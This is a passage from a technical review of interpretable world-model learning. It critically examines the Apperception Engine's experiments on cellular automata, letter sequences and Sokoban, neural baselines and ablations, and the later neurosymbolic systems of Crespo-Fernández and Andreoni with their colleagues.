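| Rhythm and music | 30 | 214.4 | 2,173 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences (Seek Whence) | 30 | 28.4 | 3,768 | 76.7% |
| Binding | 20 | 266.0 | 1,003 | 85.0% |
| Occlusion | 20 | 109.2 | 604 | 90.0% |

The inputs are tiny. The largest average is 266 bits, or about 33 characters of plain text. Memory use does not follow input size. The letter sequences have by far the least data but needed the most memory, probably because their templates start with five variables.

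In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. That makes eight possible situations and therefore 256 possible sets of rules. The engine received one run of each, on a ring of 11 cells, without being told which cells were neighbours. It predicted the final state correctly in 249 cases. For the automaton known as Rule 110, it compressed the eight situations into two rules:

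```
r(X,Y) and on(X) and off(Y)                       =>   on(Y)
r(X,Y) and r(Y,Z) and on(X) and on(Y) and on(Z)   =>   off(Y)
```

A cell turns on if the cell to its right is on, and turns off if it and both neighbours are on. The frame axiom covers every other case. The engine inferred the ring by itself and stored it in the relation `r`. Evans and colleagues say `r(X,Y)` means that Y is immediately to the right of X, but the rules and the data require the opposite. The slip is harmless here, but it shows how easily a reader can misinterpret an invented relation, even in a two-rule program.

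The music tasks consist of 20 drum rhythms and 10 nursery tunes. Each sensor reports the loudness of one note or drum on a scale from 0 to 3, which jumps to 3 when the note or drum sounds and then decays. The engine solved 22 of the 30 tasks. Its theory of *Three Blind Mice* has 10 rules and 34 initial atoms, which is large for inductive logic programming. Evans and colleagues report that in the eight failures, the engine ran out of time or memory before it found any unified theory. On the cellular automata tasks, by contrast, it always found a unified theory, but seven of those theories made a wrong prediction.

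The letter sequences come from Douglas Hofstadter's Seek Whence project and from an intelligence test called the C-test. One of the hardest begins b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b. In the engine's theory, a sensor moves around three hidden cells. Two cells always hold b, and the letter in the third advances by one each time the sensor visits it. This splits the sequence into the intended pattern of b-a-b, b-b-b, b-c-b, b-d-b and so on. The engine solved 23 of the 30 sequences, ran out of time or memory on four and gave an unintended continuation for three.

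Any finite sequence can continue in many ways. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c (one a, two b's, three c's) or d (the pairs ab, bc, cd). To limit this ambiguity, the C-test excludes any sequence for which a program almost as short as the shortest one gives a different continuation. Evans and colleagues found that Hofstadter's sequences also met this condition in the engine's own language. This makes the scoring fair, but it also favors a learner that looks for the shortest program. The score therefore measures how often the search succeeds, and gives little evidence of whether the shortest theory is the true one in less tidy data.

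Evans and colleagues describe the result on letter sequences as human-level performance, but they offer little evidence for this. They refer to a 1986 report by Meredith on 25 students who attempted a dozen Seek Whence problems, but they give no human score to compare with the engine's. The engine's 30 sequences also include the C-test items.

Binding means recognizing that signals from different senses come from the same thing. Evans and colleagues attached a light sensor to every cell of an automaton and touch sensors to two of the cells. When one of those two cells turns on, its touch sensor jumps to 3, then falls back over three steps. To predict both kinds of sensor, the engine has to connect them to the same hidden cells. It solved 17 of the 20 binding tasks. In the occlusion tasks, objects move along the rows of a grid at different speeds, and an eye below each column sees only the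 nearest object. The engine had to fill in the positions of the hidden objects, and solved 18 of 20 tasks. One of its theories used two invented predicates as a counter for an object that moves only every other step. Binding and occlusion tasks took more than two hours each on average.

The engine can also fill in missing readings and work backwards to the first state. It did both about as well as it predicted the next readings, except that it was worse at recovering the first state of cellular automata. More than half of the 256 rule sets for these automata erase all information about the first state after one step, so no method could recover it reliably.

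### What the templates gave away

Evans and colleagues call the engine general-purpose because the same code ran in all five domains. However, they wrote a separate series of templates for each domain. They point out that the automatic enumeration would eventually produce all of these templates, but acknowledge that the engine is faster with hand-written ones. Enumeration may not reach the necessary templates within a four-hour limit.

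The templates contain much of the finished theory, because a person has already decided what kinds of things it will be about. The music template has a type called "finger", which can be on a note, and includes the order of the notes and of the loudness levels. The letter-sequence template has hidden cells that hold letters and a sensor that can be on a cell, and the user supplies the order of the alphabet. The binding template includes the 11 hidden cells and relations that can attach sensors to them. The engine still had to find the rules, the starting state and the meaning of the remaining predicates, which is a substantial achievement from so little data.

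Evans and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier system by Ullman and colleagues, which learns theories such as the rules of kinship. That system needs hand-written rule patterns, so people can use it only where they already know the form of the rules. The Apperception Engine doesn't strictly need such help, but its results in all five domains come from domain-specific templates, so it is unclear how it would have scored without them.

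### The neural baselines

Evans and colleagues compared the engine with two small neural networks and two trivial methods. One trivial method always predicts the same value, and the other repeats the last state. One of the networks is a feed-forward network with two layers of 20 neurons, which predicts each sensor's value from the two preceding time steps. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network designed for sequences.

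| Percentage solved | Cellular automata | Rhythm and music | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | 97.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Same value every time | 8.6 | 2.5 | 26.7 |
| Repeat the last state | 29.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Feed-forward network | 15.5 | 1.3 | 17.9 |
| LSTM | 3.3 | 0.0 | 18.7 |

On cellular automata and letter sequences, both networks did worse than a baseline that repeats the last state. Each network started from random weights and trained only on the one short sequence it had to continue. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that having so little data explains the poor scores, but maintain that this is the only fair comparison because the engine also learns from one sequence at a time. They also withheld a convolutional structure, which would have built in the assumption that nearby cells matter most, because the engine was not given the layout of the cells either.

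The comparison gives the engine and the networks the same data but not the same prior knowledge. The engine starts with a language of objects and laws, the unity conditions and a template designed for the domain, while the networks had no equivalent. The comparison does show that a generic network cannot learn such regularities from a few hundred bits, whereas a learner with the right built-in assumptions often can.

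It has no bearing on pretrained models, which are the obvious competitors now. A large language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text, very probably including descriptions of Rule 110 and the notes of *Twinkle Twinkle Little Star*, so a useful test would need new sequences. Even then, a high score would show that the model can apply what it has learned elsewhere, which is a different ability from learning a world from 28 bits.

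### Removing parts of the engine

To find out which parts of the engine matter, Evans and colleagues removed them one at a time, a procedure known as ablation.

| Percentage solved | Full engine | No check that the theory fits the readings | No conceptual unity | No spatial unity | No cost minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 97.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| Rhythm and music | 73.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 56.6 |
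| Letter sequences | 76.7 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Without conceptual unity, the engine does about as badly as when it ignores the data. The frame axiom keeps an atom true until a constraint cancels it. According to Evans and colleagues, this ablation left the theories without constraints, so the states filled up with contradictions, such as a cell that was both on and off. The result shows that the engine's language depends on constraints. It is weaker evidence for the Kantian idea behind conceptual unity, since a language that handled persistence differently might not need the condition.

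Spatial unity made little difference. Without it, the engine solved four fewer of the 256 automata and one fewer of the 30 letter sequences. The automata losses are more informative, because a theory without spatial unity can split the ring of cells into separate clusters, and such theories tend to predict badly. The music results could not change, because the user had already supplied a relation connecting all the notes. In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans and colleagues concede that they had assumed the condition was useful "in deference to Kant" and that some domains may not need it. The ablations leave out the binding tasks, which would have been a better test because in them spatial unity forces the engine to link sensors with no direct relation to each other.

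The reported experiments removed only two of the four unity conditions, and only one of those removals had a large effect. Yet the introductions to both papers describe a noticeable decline when each of the four was switched off.

Cost minimization helped mainly with music, where the engine solved about five more tasks with it than without. Elsewhere, the first theory found was nearly always good enough, likely because the engine tries small templates first, which favours small theories even without minimization. Finding the lowest-cost theory takes much longer than finding any theory, so Evans and colleagues suggest omitting minimization where it adds little accuracy, although they also value short theories for being easier to read.

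### Wrong readings

Everything so far assumes that readings may be missing but are never wrong. A single error can distort the whole theory. In one example from the preprint of the main paper, Evans and colleagues gave the engine 20 readings of `p` with one stray `q` in third place. The engine treated the stray reading as correct and invented three predicates to count the steps until the `q` appears.

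Their remedy is to let a theory leave some readings unexplained, at a price:

$$\text{cost}_{\text{noise}}(\theta) = \text{len}(\theta) + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{T} |S_i \setminus A_i|$$

Here $\text{len}(\theta)$ is the length of the theory, $S_i \setminus A_i$ is the set of readings at step $i$ that are absent from the theory's trace, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each such reading. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if each extra atom in a theory halves its prior probability and each unexplained reading halves the probability of the data.

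When data are scarce, dismissing them as errors can give a lower (better) score than explaining them. The two-sensor sequence contains 14 readings, so an empty theory that explains none of them scores 14. Evans and colleagues state that any proper explanation scores higher, but by their own earlier count, the hidden-cell theory explains every reading with a score of 12. Their general point still holds, because each new reading raises the empty theory's score, while a correct theory's score stays the same.

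They measured this trade-off on ten simple sequences. The original engine solved all ten once it had 10 time steps, and the noise-tolerant version needed 30. They then changed some of the readings at random in sequences of 100 steps. The original engine fell to chance as soon as there was any error, whereas the tolerant version was still 88% accurate with 30% of the readings wrong. These sequences are much easier than the five domains, and the errors were random. If a faulty sensor made the same mistake every time, the engine would learn the mistake as a law.

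### The comparison with ILASP

The closest rival at the time was ILASP, a system that learns answer set programs from examples. It could solve the two-sensor example but ran out of memory on the cellular automata, the music and the letter sequences. Evans and colleagues therefore compared the size of the two systems' instantiated programs on one automaton, Rule 245, as the number of cells increased.

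| Cells | Apperception Engine (MB) | ILASP (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 60.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 692.8 |
| 8 | 31.7 | 2,585.1 |
| 11 | 82.6 | 6,464.1 |

ILASP writes out every possible rule as a separate clause and then selects which ones to use. With 15 possible atoms and up to four conditions per rule, there can be as many as $15^5$ (759,375) clauses. The Apperception Engine instead has only a few empty slots for rules, and the solver chooses which atoms to put in them.

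The engine's program and ILASP's grow at nearly the same proportional rate. Between 2 and 11 cells, the engine's becomes 138 times as large and ILASP's 106 times. Both grow roughly as the cube of the number of cells, as one would expect with three variables. Evans and colleagues write that ILASP's program grows much faster, but this is true only of the increase in megabytes. The engine's better encoding makes its program roughly 80 to 100 times smaller than ILASP's, which was enough to make these tasks possible but doesn't change how the problem grows. At the same rate, the engine would need about 60 gigabytes for 100 cells.

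Evans and colleagues accept that the size of the search restricts the engine to small and medium-sized problems. They list two more limits. The engine needs another system to turn continuous measurements into categories, and its rules are deterministic. For larger problems, they propose that the engine learn in stages and reuse what it has learned, instead of starting afresh on every sequence as it did in the experiments.

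### Learners with and without hidden states

Other logic-based learners avoid part of this search by giving up hidden states. LFIT, which Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama described in 2014, learns causal rules from pairs of successive states. It can combine several recordings and use negative conditions, and later versions handle probabilities, longer memory and continuous data. But Evans and colleagues point out that on cellular automata, the user has to tell LFIT which cells are neighbours.

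They also give a short sequence that no learner of this type can explain: `p`, `p`, `q`, `q`, `q` and so on. The state `p` leads to `p` the first time and to `q` the second, so no rule that looks only at the visible state can predict both transitions. The engine explains the sequence by inventing two predicates that distinguish the first `p` from the second.

The engine also does not handle actions. In 2007, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling had already published a system that learned rules for the effects of a robot's actions, with probabilities for outcomes such as a gripper failing to pick up a brick. A planner could use these rules to earn more reward. However, the system required every fact about the state to be visible and assumed that exactly one rule applies at each step. That assumption fails for a cellular automaton, because all its cells change at once.

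The most recent work combines actions with learning during play. Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models Through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, built an agent that corrects its world model after every move. They reject the Apperception Engine's approach as too expensive for an agent that has to act in real time in a large environment. Their model has rules for the atoms that an action adds and rules for the atoms that it removes:

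$$S_{t+1} = (S_t \setminus D) \cup A$$

where $D$ is the set of removed atoms and $A$ the set of added ones. Before each move, the agent predicts the next state. If something happens that it did not predict, it adds every rule that could explain the change. If a predicted change fails to happen, it deletes the rules responsible.

The new rules must fit patterns called metarules, such as "P(X,Y) if Q(X,Y) and R(Y)". If Q is "moves to" and R is "is lava", P becomes a new predicate meaning "moves into lava". The agent stores each invented predicate and reuses it in later rules. Because the agent works with the patterns without instantiating them for every object, the computation needed to find rules depends on the number of metarules and predicates and on how deeply definitions may nest, but not on the size of the grid.

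The test was Lava Crossing, a MiniHack grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. On a 10 × 10 grid, the symbolic agent died once, reached the goal on its second attempt and succeeded consistently afterwards. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural network by trial and error, first succeeded on its 129th attempt and began to converge only around the 300th. The symbolic model also worked on a larger grid without further learning.

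Crespo-Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that a logic-based learner should outperform a neural one on a grid world. Their agent receives the state as atoms, and the user supplies the metarules, the types of the basic predicates and background knowledge such as which squares are adjacent. The evidence also comes from a single game. The finished model has 43 clauses, 28 of which define invented predicates. That is a lot for such a simple game, partly because the agent keeps every rule that no observation has contradicted, whereas the Apperception Engine searches for the smallest set that works.

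"Predicate invention" also means something narrower here. Each invented predicate is shorthand for a combination of things the agent can already see, and the method requires a fully visible, deterministic environment. It therefore cannot explain `p`, `p`, `q`, or posit an unseen cell. A single false observation is also enough to make it delete a correct rule.

As a next step, Crespo-Fernández and colleagues suggest having the agent test its rules by bringing about a rule's conditions and checking whether the predicted change follows, much like forcing a sensor off in the two-sensor example.

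## Learning the rules of Sokoban from noisy images

Every system in the previous section received its data as atoms. A person or another program had already determined that a sensor was on, or that a square held lava. A camera supplies only pixels, so in *Making sense of raw input*, Evans and colleagues used a small neural network to turn pixels into atoms for the Apperception Engine. A single solver searched for the network's weights and the theory's rules at the same time.

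### Unsure readings

A network's reading of an image is often uncertain, so the engine first had to accept disjunctions, statements that at least one of several atoms is true. If an image could show a 1 or a 6, the input for that step is `value(s,1) or value(s,6)`, where `s` is the sensor. A theory explains the input if its trace makes at least one atom in each disjunction true at the right time. The unity conditions do not change.

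Evans and colleagues tested this on ten number sequences. They replaced each number with an image of a handwritten digit, including some chosen to be hard to read, and passed the images to a network that could already recognize digits. The disjunction for each image included every digit that the network gave a probability above 0.1. One sequence, which starts 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, is a numerical version of the letter sequence b, a, b, b, b in the previous section, and the engine again explained it with a sensor that circles three cells. For the image at step 15, the network rated a 6 as more likely than a 1. The engine still read the image as a 1, because the sensor is on a cell that holds 1 at that step and no comparably simple theory produces a 6.

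A few ambiguous images made little difference to the engine's accuracy, which fell badly only when about 10 of the 12 images in a sequence were ambiguous. An LSTM that used the same digit network and trained on a single example lost less accuracy as the ambiguity grew, and more training examples solved the problem. The LSTM learned the parts of a sequence that stay the same, such as the repeated 1s, but not that 2 comes after 1. The engine didn't have to learn the order of the numbers because the researchers supplied it.

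### A neural network written as a logic program

The digit network had fixed weights. In the other experiments the engine had to learn the weights too, which is awkward for a solver that chooses between atoms and cannot adjust real numbers by small amounts. Evans and colleagues therefore used a binary neural network, in which every weight and every activation is 0 or 1. A node with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ switches on if at least half of the inputs equal their weights:

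$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i = w_i] \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{n}{2} \right\rceil$$

For example, the inputs 1, 0, 1 match the weights 1, 1, 1 in two of three places, so the node switches on.

Evans prints the whole network as an answer set program in his thesis. With the names simplified, the line that chooses the weights is:

```
0 { weight(X, Y, 0) ; weight(X, Y, 1) } 1 :- next_layer(X, Y).
```

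It lets the solver give the connection from node X to node Y a weight of 0, a weight of 1, or no connection. Each weight is an atom that the solver chooses, much as it chooses the initial conditions and rules of a theory. A single search then determines both what the pixels show and what laws the objects in them obey. The way the network sorts images limits which rules fit, and a rule that makes the sequence simple can determine how an ambiguous image is classified. Most hybrids instead rebuild logic inside a neural network so that gradient descent can train the whole system.

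### Why the engine bothers to see differences

As in the light-sensor experiment, a learner that chooses its own categories can put everything into one class, so that nothing ever changes. The score has to make this unattractive:

$$\text{score} = -\,\text{len}(\theta) \;-\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \log_2 n_{ij}$$

The first term is the length of the theory. In the second, $i$ runs over time steps and $j$ over the patches of each image. The theory assigns patch $j$ at step $i$ to some class, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of different patches in the recording that the network would accept as members of that class. A higher score is better, and broad classes lower the score more than narrow ones do.

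This formula, like the one for wrong readings, follows from Bayes' rule. The derivation also assumes that all settings of the weights are equally likely beforehand and that, once the theory has fixed the class of a patch, each of the $n_{ij}$ patches in that class appears with probability $1/n_{ij}$. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum.

Evans and colleagues use the sequence ababab as an example. Two bits encode each letter, 00 or 01 for a and 10 or 11 for b, and the engine receives only the bit pairs 00, 10, 01, 11, 01, 10. In the useful interpretation, the network sorts the pairs by their first bit into classes `p` and `q`. The theory starts with `p(s)` and has the rules `p(X) => q(X)` and `q(X) => p(X)`. In the degenerate interpretation, all four pairs belong to `p` and the theory is just `p(s)`.

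| Interpretation | Length of theory | Pairs per class | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between `p` and `q` | 5 | 2 | 6 × log₂ 2 = 6 | −5 − 6 = −11 |
| Everything is `p` | 1 | 4 | 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 | −1 − 12 = −13 |

The useful theory's score is higher by 2. After $T$ steps the scores are $-(5+T)$ and $-(1+2T)$, so the two would tie at four steps and differ by 16 at 20 steps.

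The second term cannot find the right categories by itself. Sorting the pairs by their second bit also gives two classes of two, and the same 6 points. But the sequence then reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which needs a longer theory. The engine prefers the first bit only because the resulting sequence follows a simpler law. It is also worth noticing what the formula leaves out. Every atom of the theory has a price and the network's weights have none, so the score keeps the readable part short but puts no pressure on the unreadable part to be simple. (Evans mentions that the solver could also minimize the number of connections.)

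A harder version of this puzzle, which Evans and colleagues call fuzzy sequences, tests whether the engine can divide the input into units itself. They took patterns such as aabbaabb, replaced each letter with a random string of bits, let some strings stand for either letter, and joined the strings without marking the boundaries. The engine tried several combinations of string length and number of letters. For aabbaabb with three bits per letter, the right combination produced the pattern ppqqppqq, with two invented predicates to count the repeats, while one wrong combination produced a world in which nothing changes. In all six sequences, the interpretation with the highest score also predicted the held-out data correctly. This is good evidence that the score favors the right interpretation, although the engine had only six combinations to choose from each time, and the right one was always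 among them. LSTMs trained on a single sequence learned only two or three of the six, and much larger LSTMs memorized the data.

### The Sokoban recordings

Each recording of Sokoban, the block-pushing puzzle, pairs images of 20 × 20 black or white pixels with the player's moves (north, east, south or west). Each image shows a board of 4 × 4 squares, each 5 × 5 pixels, and random pixel flips make every drawing of a man or a block slightly different. Unlike the 2019 engine, this one accepts actions, which it can use in rules but does not have to explain.

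The engine applies the same binary network to each of the 16 squares, and the network classifies the square as containing an object of type 1, an object of type 2, or nothing. There is one object of type 1 (the man, `o1`) and two of type 2 (the blocks, `o2` and `o3`), so an output of "type 2" becomes the disjunction "`o2` is here or `o3` is here". The uncertainty is about which block is in the square, whereas in the digit images it was about what the picture showed. To resolve it, the solver has to track each block from image to image.

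From one recording of 17 steps, the engine found a theory with 12 rules, three for each direction. These are the rules for north:

```
action(north) and in1(X,C1) and below(C2,C1)                 =>   in1(X,C2)
in1(X,C1) and in2(Y,C2) and below(C2,C1) and action(north)   ->   p1(Y)
p1(Y) and in2(Y,C1) and below(C2,C1)                         =>   in2(Y,C2)
```

Here `in1(X,C)` puts the man in cell C, `in2(Y,C)` puts a block there, and `below(C2,C1)` means that C1 is directly below C2. The top rule moves the man up one cell. When the man is just below a block and goes north, the next rule gives the block `p1`, a property that the engine invented and that is not directly visible in the images. The last rule moves any block with that property up one cell. So `p1` means "being pushed north", and `p2`, `p3` and `p4` are the equivalent properties for the other directions.

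The start of the recording shows the rules at work. Positions give the column and then the row, counted from the top left.

| Step | Man | Block `o2` | Block `o3` | Action | Invented atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,4) | (3,3) | (4,1) | north | `p1(o2)` |
| 2 | (3,3) | (3,2) | (4,1) | east | |
| 3 | (4,3) | (3,2) | (4,1) | north | |
| 4 | (4,2) | (3,2) | (4,1) | west | `p4(o2)` |
| 5 | (3,2) | (2,2) | (4,1) | west | `p4(o2)` |

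At step 1 the man pushes `o2` upwards, then walks around it and pushes it to the left.

Evans and colleagues used ten recordings of 22 steps. They gave the engine the first 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 17 steps and tested it on the rest. To pass, a model had to accept every correct drawing of the next board and reject every incorrect one. Three recordings led to theories that passed on every held-out step, including the one theory that is correct on every map. According to Evans and colleagues, most of the other recordings did not contain enough information. This is probably because each direction has its own rules and its own invented predicate, so the engine can't learn about pushes south from a push west. If the man never pushes a block south in the steps the engine is given, the simplest theory leaves that rule out, and it will still pass if he doesn't push one south in the held-out steps.

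The search was limited to 48 hours per recording, and a single 17-step recording took the full 48 hours and 5 GB of memory on a four-core desktop computer. Those 17 images contain 6,800 pixels, which is far more data than the few hundred bits of the earlier tasks but very little compared with video. Evans and colleagues wanted to move on to Atari games, but they admit that a game like Pac-Man is harder in every respect, with more pixels, more objects, longer recordings and more complicated rules.

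### What the proof covers

Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2022) write in *Making Sense of Raw Input (Extended Abstract)* that, to their knowledge, their system is the first to learn provably correct rules of a non-trivial game from raw pixels. The proof shows that if the trace contains a board and an action, the next state contains the board the real game would produce.

This holds only for legal moves. According to a footnote in the 2021 paper, the theory does not represent which actions are available, such as when a block cannot move because another block is behind it. The rules above still give a result for illegal moves. Suppose a block is in the top row and the man, just below it, goes north. The first rule moves the man into the block's cell. The last rule does not apply because there is no cell above, so the block stays where it is and the two share a cell. If a second block is in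 the way instead, the first one moves on top of it. In the real game, neither the man nor the block would move in either case. This is a serious gap because the puzzle's difficulty comes from blocks getting in the way. A planner that relied on this theory alone would push blocks through each other, so it needs a separate list of legal moves.

### Neural baselines and the cost of small errors

Evans and colleagues compared the engine with two LSTMs. One predicts the next image directly. The other passes its prediction through a bottleneck of nearly discrete values, one set per square. A person can roughly read the resulting state, but the transition function stays opaque. Both received the images already cut into 5 × 5 squares. Neither learned to separate right boards from wrong ones perfectly, whether trained on one recording or 10,000. Their accuracy rose with more data and then levelled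 off, and it depended heavily on the random starting weights. The LSTM with the bottleneck tracked the blocks well but tended to lose track of the man, who takes up fewer pixels.

The engine, by contrast, needed one recording. But *Apperception*, a book chapter on the same experiment, calls it a "single carefully-chosen example", and seven of the ten recordings did not produce an accurate theory. The comparison therefore shows how little data the engine needs when the recording contains every kind of move, but not how well it would do with a recording picked at random. The LSTMs were also small and had to learn that objects persist, which is built into the engine's language.

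Larger neural models do better. Evans and colleagues cite work by Buesing and colleagues from 2018 in which a network reached 99% accuracy per step, though they say that such networks need millions of recordings and usually fail on boards of a different size. They argue that even 99% is not enough for planning, because errors compound over a long rollout:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$$

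Only about 13% of 200-step predictions would be correct at every step. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.97% accuracy per step.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If an agent replans from a new image after each move, an error in its prediction 40 steps ahead may never matter. Errors also tend to cluster. For example, a model that is wrong only when two blocks touch could predict every plan that keeps them apart perfectly but be useless for the rest. Still, Sokoban suits the argument well because the man can push blocks but not pull them, so replanning can't free a block he has already pushed into a corner.

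### How raw the input was

The engine learned which patches of pixels were men and which were blocks without any labels for them. At the same time, it learned the identity of each block, the 12 rules and the idea of pushing. This is an advance on an engine that needed all its data as atoms.

The system received a good deal of help. Evans and colleagues gave it the size of the squares, which they call "a substantial piece of information", and every object fits exactly inside one square. They also specified which squares are next to or below which, that each object is in exactly one square, and that the player takes exactly one action at a time. They list the number of object types among the things they provided, whereas *Apperception* reports that they searched over the numbers of types and objects and fixed only the size of the squares. The action labels were always correct, and the noise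 affected only the drawings. A push always worked, and nothing happened off-screen.

Most importantly, a program drew these images from a symbolic board, so there were exact objects, cells and rules for a learner to recover. The fuzzy sequences have no grid, but they also come from a hidden string of symbols. Neither experiment shows that the method would work on a photograph of a kitchen, where nobody knows beforehand that a small set of discrete categories is enough. Evans and colleagues accept that the engine could find only a crude discrete approximation of something like the flow of a liquid.

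### What a reader can check

A reader of the Sokoban theory can see which objects exist, where the engine placed each one at every step, and which rules moved it. The reader can also compare the network's output for each square with the image and spot a block that the network missed.

The reason for that answer stays in the weights. Writing the network as a logic program doesn't help, because an atom that sets the weight between node 7 and node 3 to 1 is explicit but doesn't refer to men or blocks. The example network in Evans's thesis has 25 inputs, one for each pixel in a Sokoban square, followed by 15 hidden nodes and 10 outputs, which allows 550 connections. Because a 5 × 5 square has only $2^{25}$ possible patterns, about 34 million, an auditor could use a computer to test them all and list every pattern that the network accepts as a man. Someone would then have to decide which of those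 patterns ought to count, and a photograph has far too many possible patterns for this method to work.

The proof about maps of any size covers the rules but not the network that reads the board. Suppose a network read each square correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would read all 16 squares correctly about 85% of the time, but all 100 squares of a 10 × 10 board only 37% of the time. These errors do less harm than errors in the rules, because a plan needs only one reading of the board and every later step is symbolic. But if that reading is wrong, the plan starts from the wrong board, even if the rules are correct.

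Solving for the network and the rules together makes them harder to check separately. The solver chose the network's categories partly because they allow a short theory, so the rules' fit to the network's readings is weaker evidence than it would be with an independently trained network. For independent evidence, an auditor has to label some boards by hand and compare the network's readings with those labels.

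## Neural perception joined to written rules: Concept-Grounded World Models

The Sokoban engine searched for its rules and its network's weights together, which took 48 hours for a single 17-step recording. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) presents the Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM), in which people instead write all the rules and a neural network learns only to recognize the things the rules mention.

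### Three kinds of rule

People write the rules in linear temporal logic on finite traces, which adds operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The formulas have three jobs:

```
transition rule:   agent(1,2) and right and not wall(1,3)  ->  next agent(1,3)
constraint:        always not (agent(1,2) and wall(1,2))
specification:     eventually the agent is on the goal
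```

Transition rules are causal rules that make up the transition function. Constraints must hold in every recording. The term is broader here than in the Apperception Engine, where a constraint only lists alternatives. A specification is true of some recordings and false of others. Each training recording comes with a yes-or-no label for each specification, but its individual images and squares are not labeled. In Two Rooms, one of the two test games, the three labels record whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened.

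A neural encoder turns each image into a number between 0 and 1 for every atom. Two Rooms has six concepts (agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door) and 135 squares, which makes 810 atoms. The encoder processes each square separately, using the same weights for every square. The predictor, which computes the next state, has no weights and only applies the transition rules.

The encoder can learn what a single square contains from a label on a whole recording, because the constraints connect the two. Suppose a recording is labeled "eventually on lava". Another constraint allows the agent to be on lava only at the last step, so the agent must be on lava then. If it was in square (4,6) just before and moved east, the square to the east must be lava.

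### Fuzzy truth values

Training by gradient descent needs formulas whose truth changes smoothly as the encoder's numbers change. Fuzzy logic provides this by giving every formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the product version, for degrees $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{not } a = 1-a \qquad a \text{ and } b = ab \qquad a \text{ or } b = a+b-ab$$

"If $a$ then $b$" means "not $a$, or $b$", which is true to degree $1 - a(1-b)$. "Always" joins all the time steps with "and", while "eventually" joins them with "or". If the encoder gives "the agent is on the goal" degrees of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three steps, "eventually on the goal" is true to degree $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.838$.

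One constraint in the paper concerns an agent that tries to move right and stays where it is, which means that there is a wall to its right:

```
agent(1,2) and right and next agent(1,2)   ->   wall(1,3)
```

Suppose the encoder gives the agent's position a degree of 0.9 in the first image and 0.8 in the next, and gives the wall only 0.3. The action is known, so `right` is 1. The condition of the rule, called its antecedent, is true to degree $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and the whole rule to degree $1 - 0.72 \times 0.7 = 0.496$. The encoder can raise this figure in two ways:

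| Encoder's readings | Agent, first image | Agent, next image | Wall | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.496 |
| After learning to recognize the wall | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.928 |
| After ceasing to recognize the agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.993 |

Losing the agent raises the figure more than finding the wall does. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in general terms. A network can satisfy "if P then Q" by never outputting P, and so never learn Q.

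Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the gradient from the antecedents of such rules. The encoder's prediction about the agent still counts as evidence when the system evaluates the rule, but the rule can change only the prediction about the wall. The encoder learns where the agent is from other constraints, including one that every image contains exactly one agent. An encoder that never finds an agent violates that constraint, but without the block, gradient descent could still get stuck predicting an empty board before it reaches a solution.

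### The loss and the planner

Training minimizes the sum of four terms, and changes only the encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{H}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}$ compares the truth of each specification with its label. With a truth of 0.838, the loss is $-\ln 0.838 = 0.18$ if the agent did reach the goal and $-\ln 0.162 = 1.82$ if it did not.
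- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ is the average of $-\ln v$ over the constraints, where $v$ is a constraint's degree of truth.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ compares the state that the transition rules predict with the state that the encoder reads from the next image.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{H}}$ discourages the encoder from settling on 0 or 1 too early. Its weight $\lambda$ falls to zero halfway through training.

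Planning uses the same machinery with the encoder frozen. The encoder reads the first image, and the planner starts with 128 random plans in which every action at every step has a degree of truth. The transition rules update the state step by step under each plan, and gradient ascent adjusts the actions to make a goal formula such as "eventually on the goal" as true as possible. The agent then executes the best plan, taking the action with the highest degree of truth at each step, without looking at another image.

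Andreoni and colleagues say that any plan the system finds is automatically safe because the transition rules end the episode when the agent touches lava. However, the transition rules printed in their appendix mention lava only to state that it doesn't move. Taken literally, they would let an imagined agent walk across lava to the goal. The rule that lava ends the episode appears among the constraints, which the system uses for training. The code presumably applies it during planning too, since the plans mostly succeed on maps full of lava. A goal formula such as "not on lava until on the goal" would remove the doubt. Readers can find gaps like this in written rules, but people can also leave such gaps when they write them.

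### Ice Slider and Two Rooms

In Ice Slider, the agent slides across an 8 × 8 grid until it hits a rock or the edge, and must stop on the goal. In Two Rooms, it must step on a button to open a door, enter the other room and reach the goal without touching lava. Andreoni and colleagues trained on 50 to 3,200 recordings, with ten random starts for each setting.

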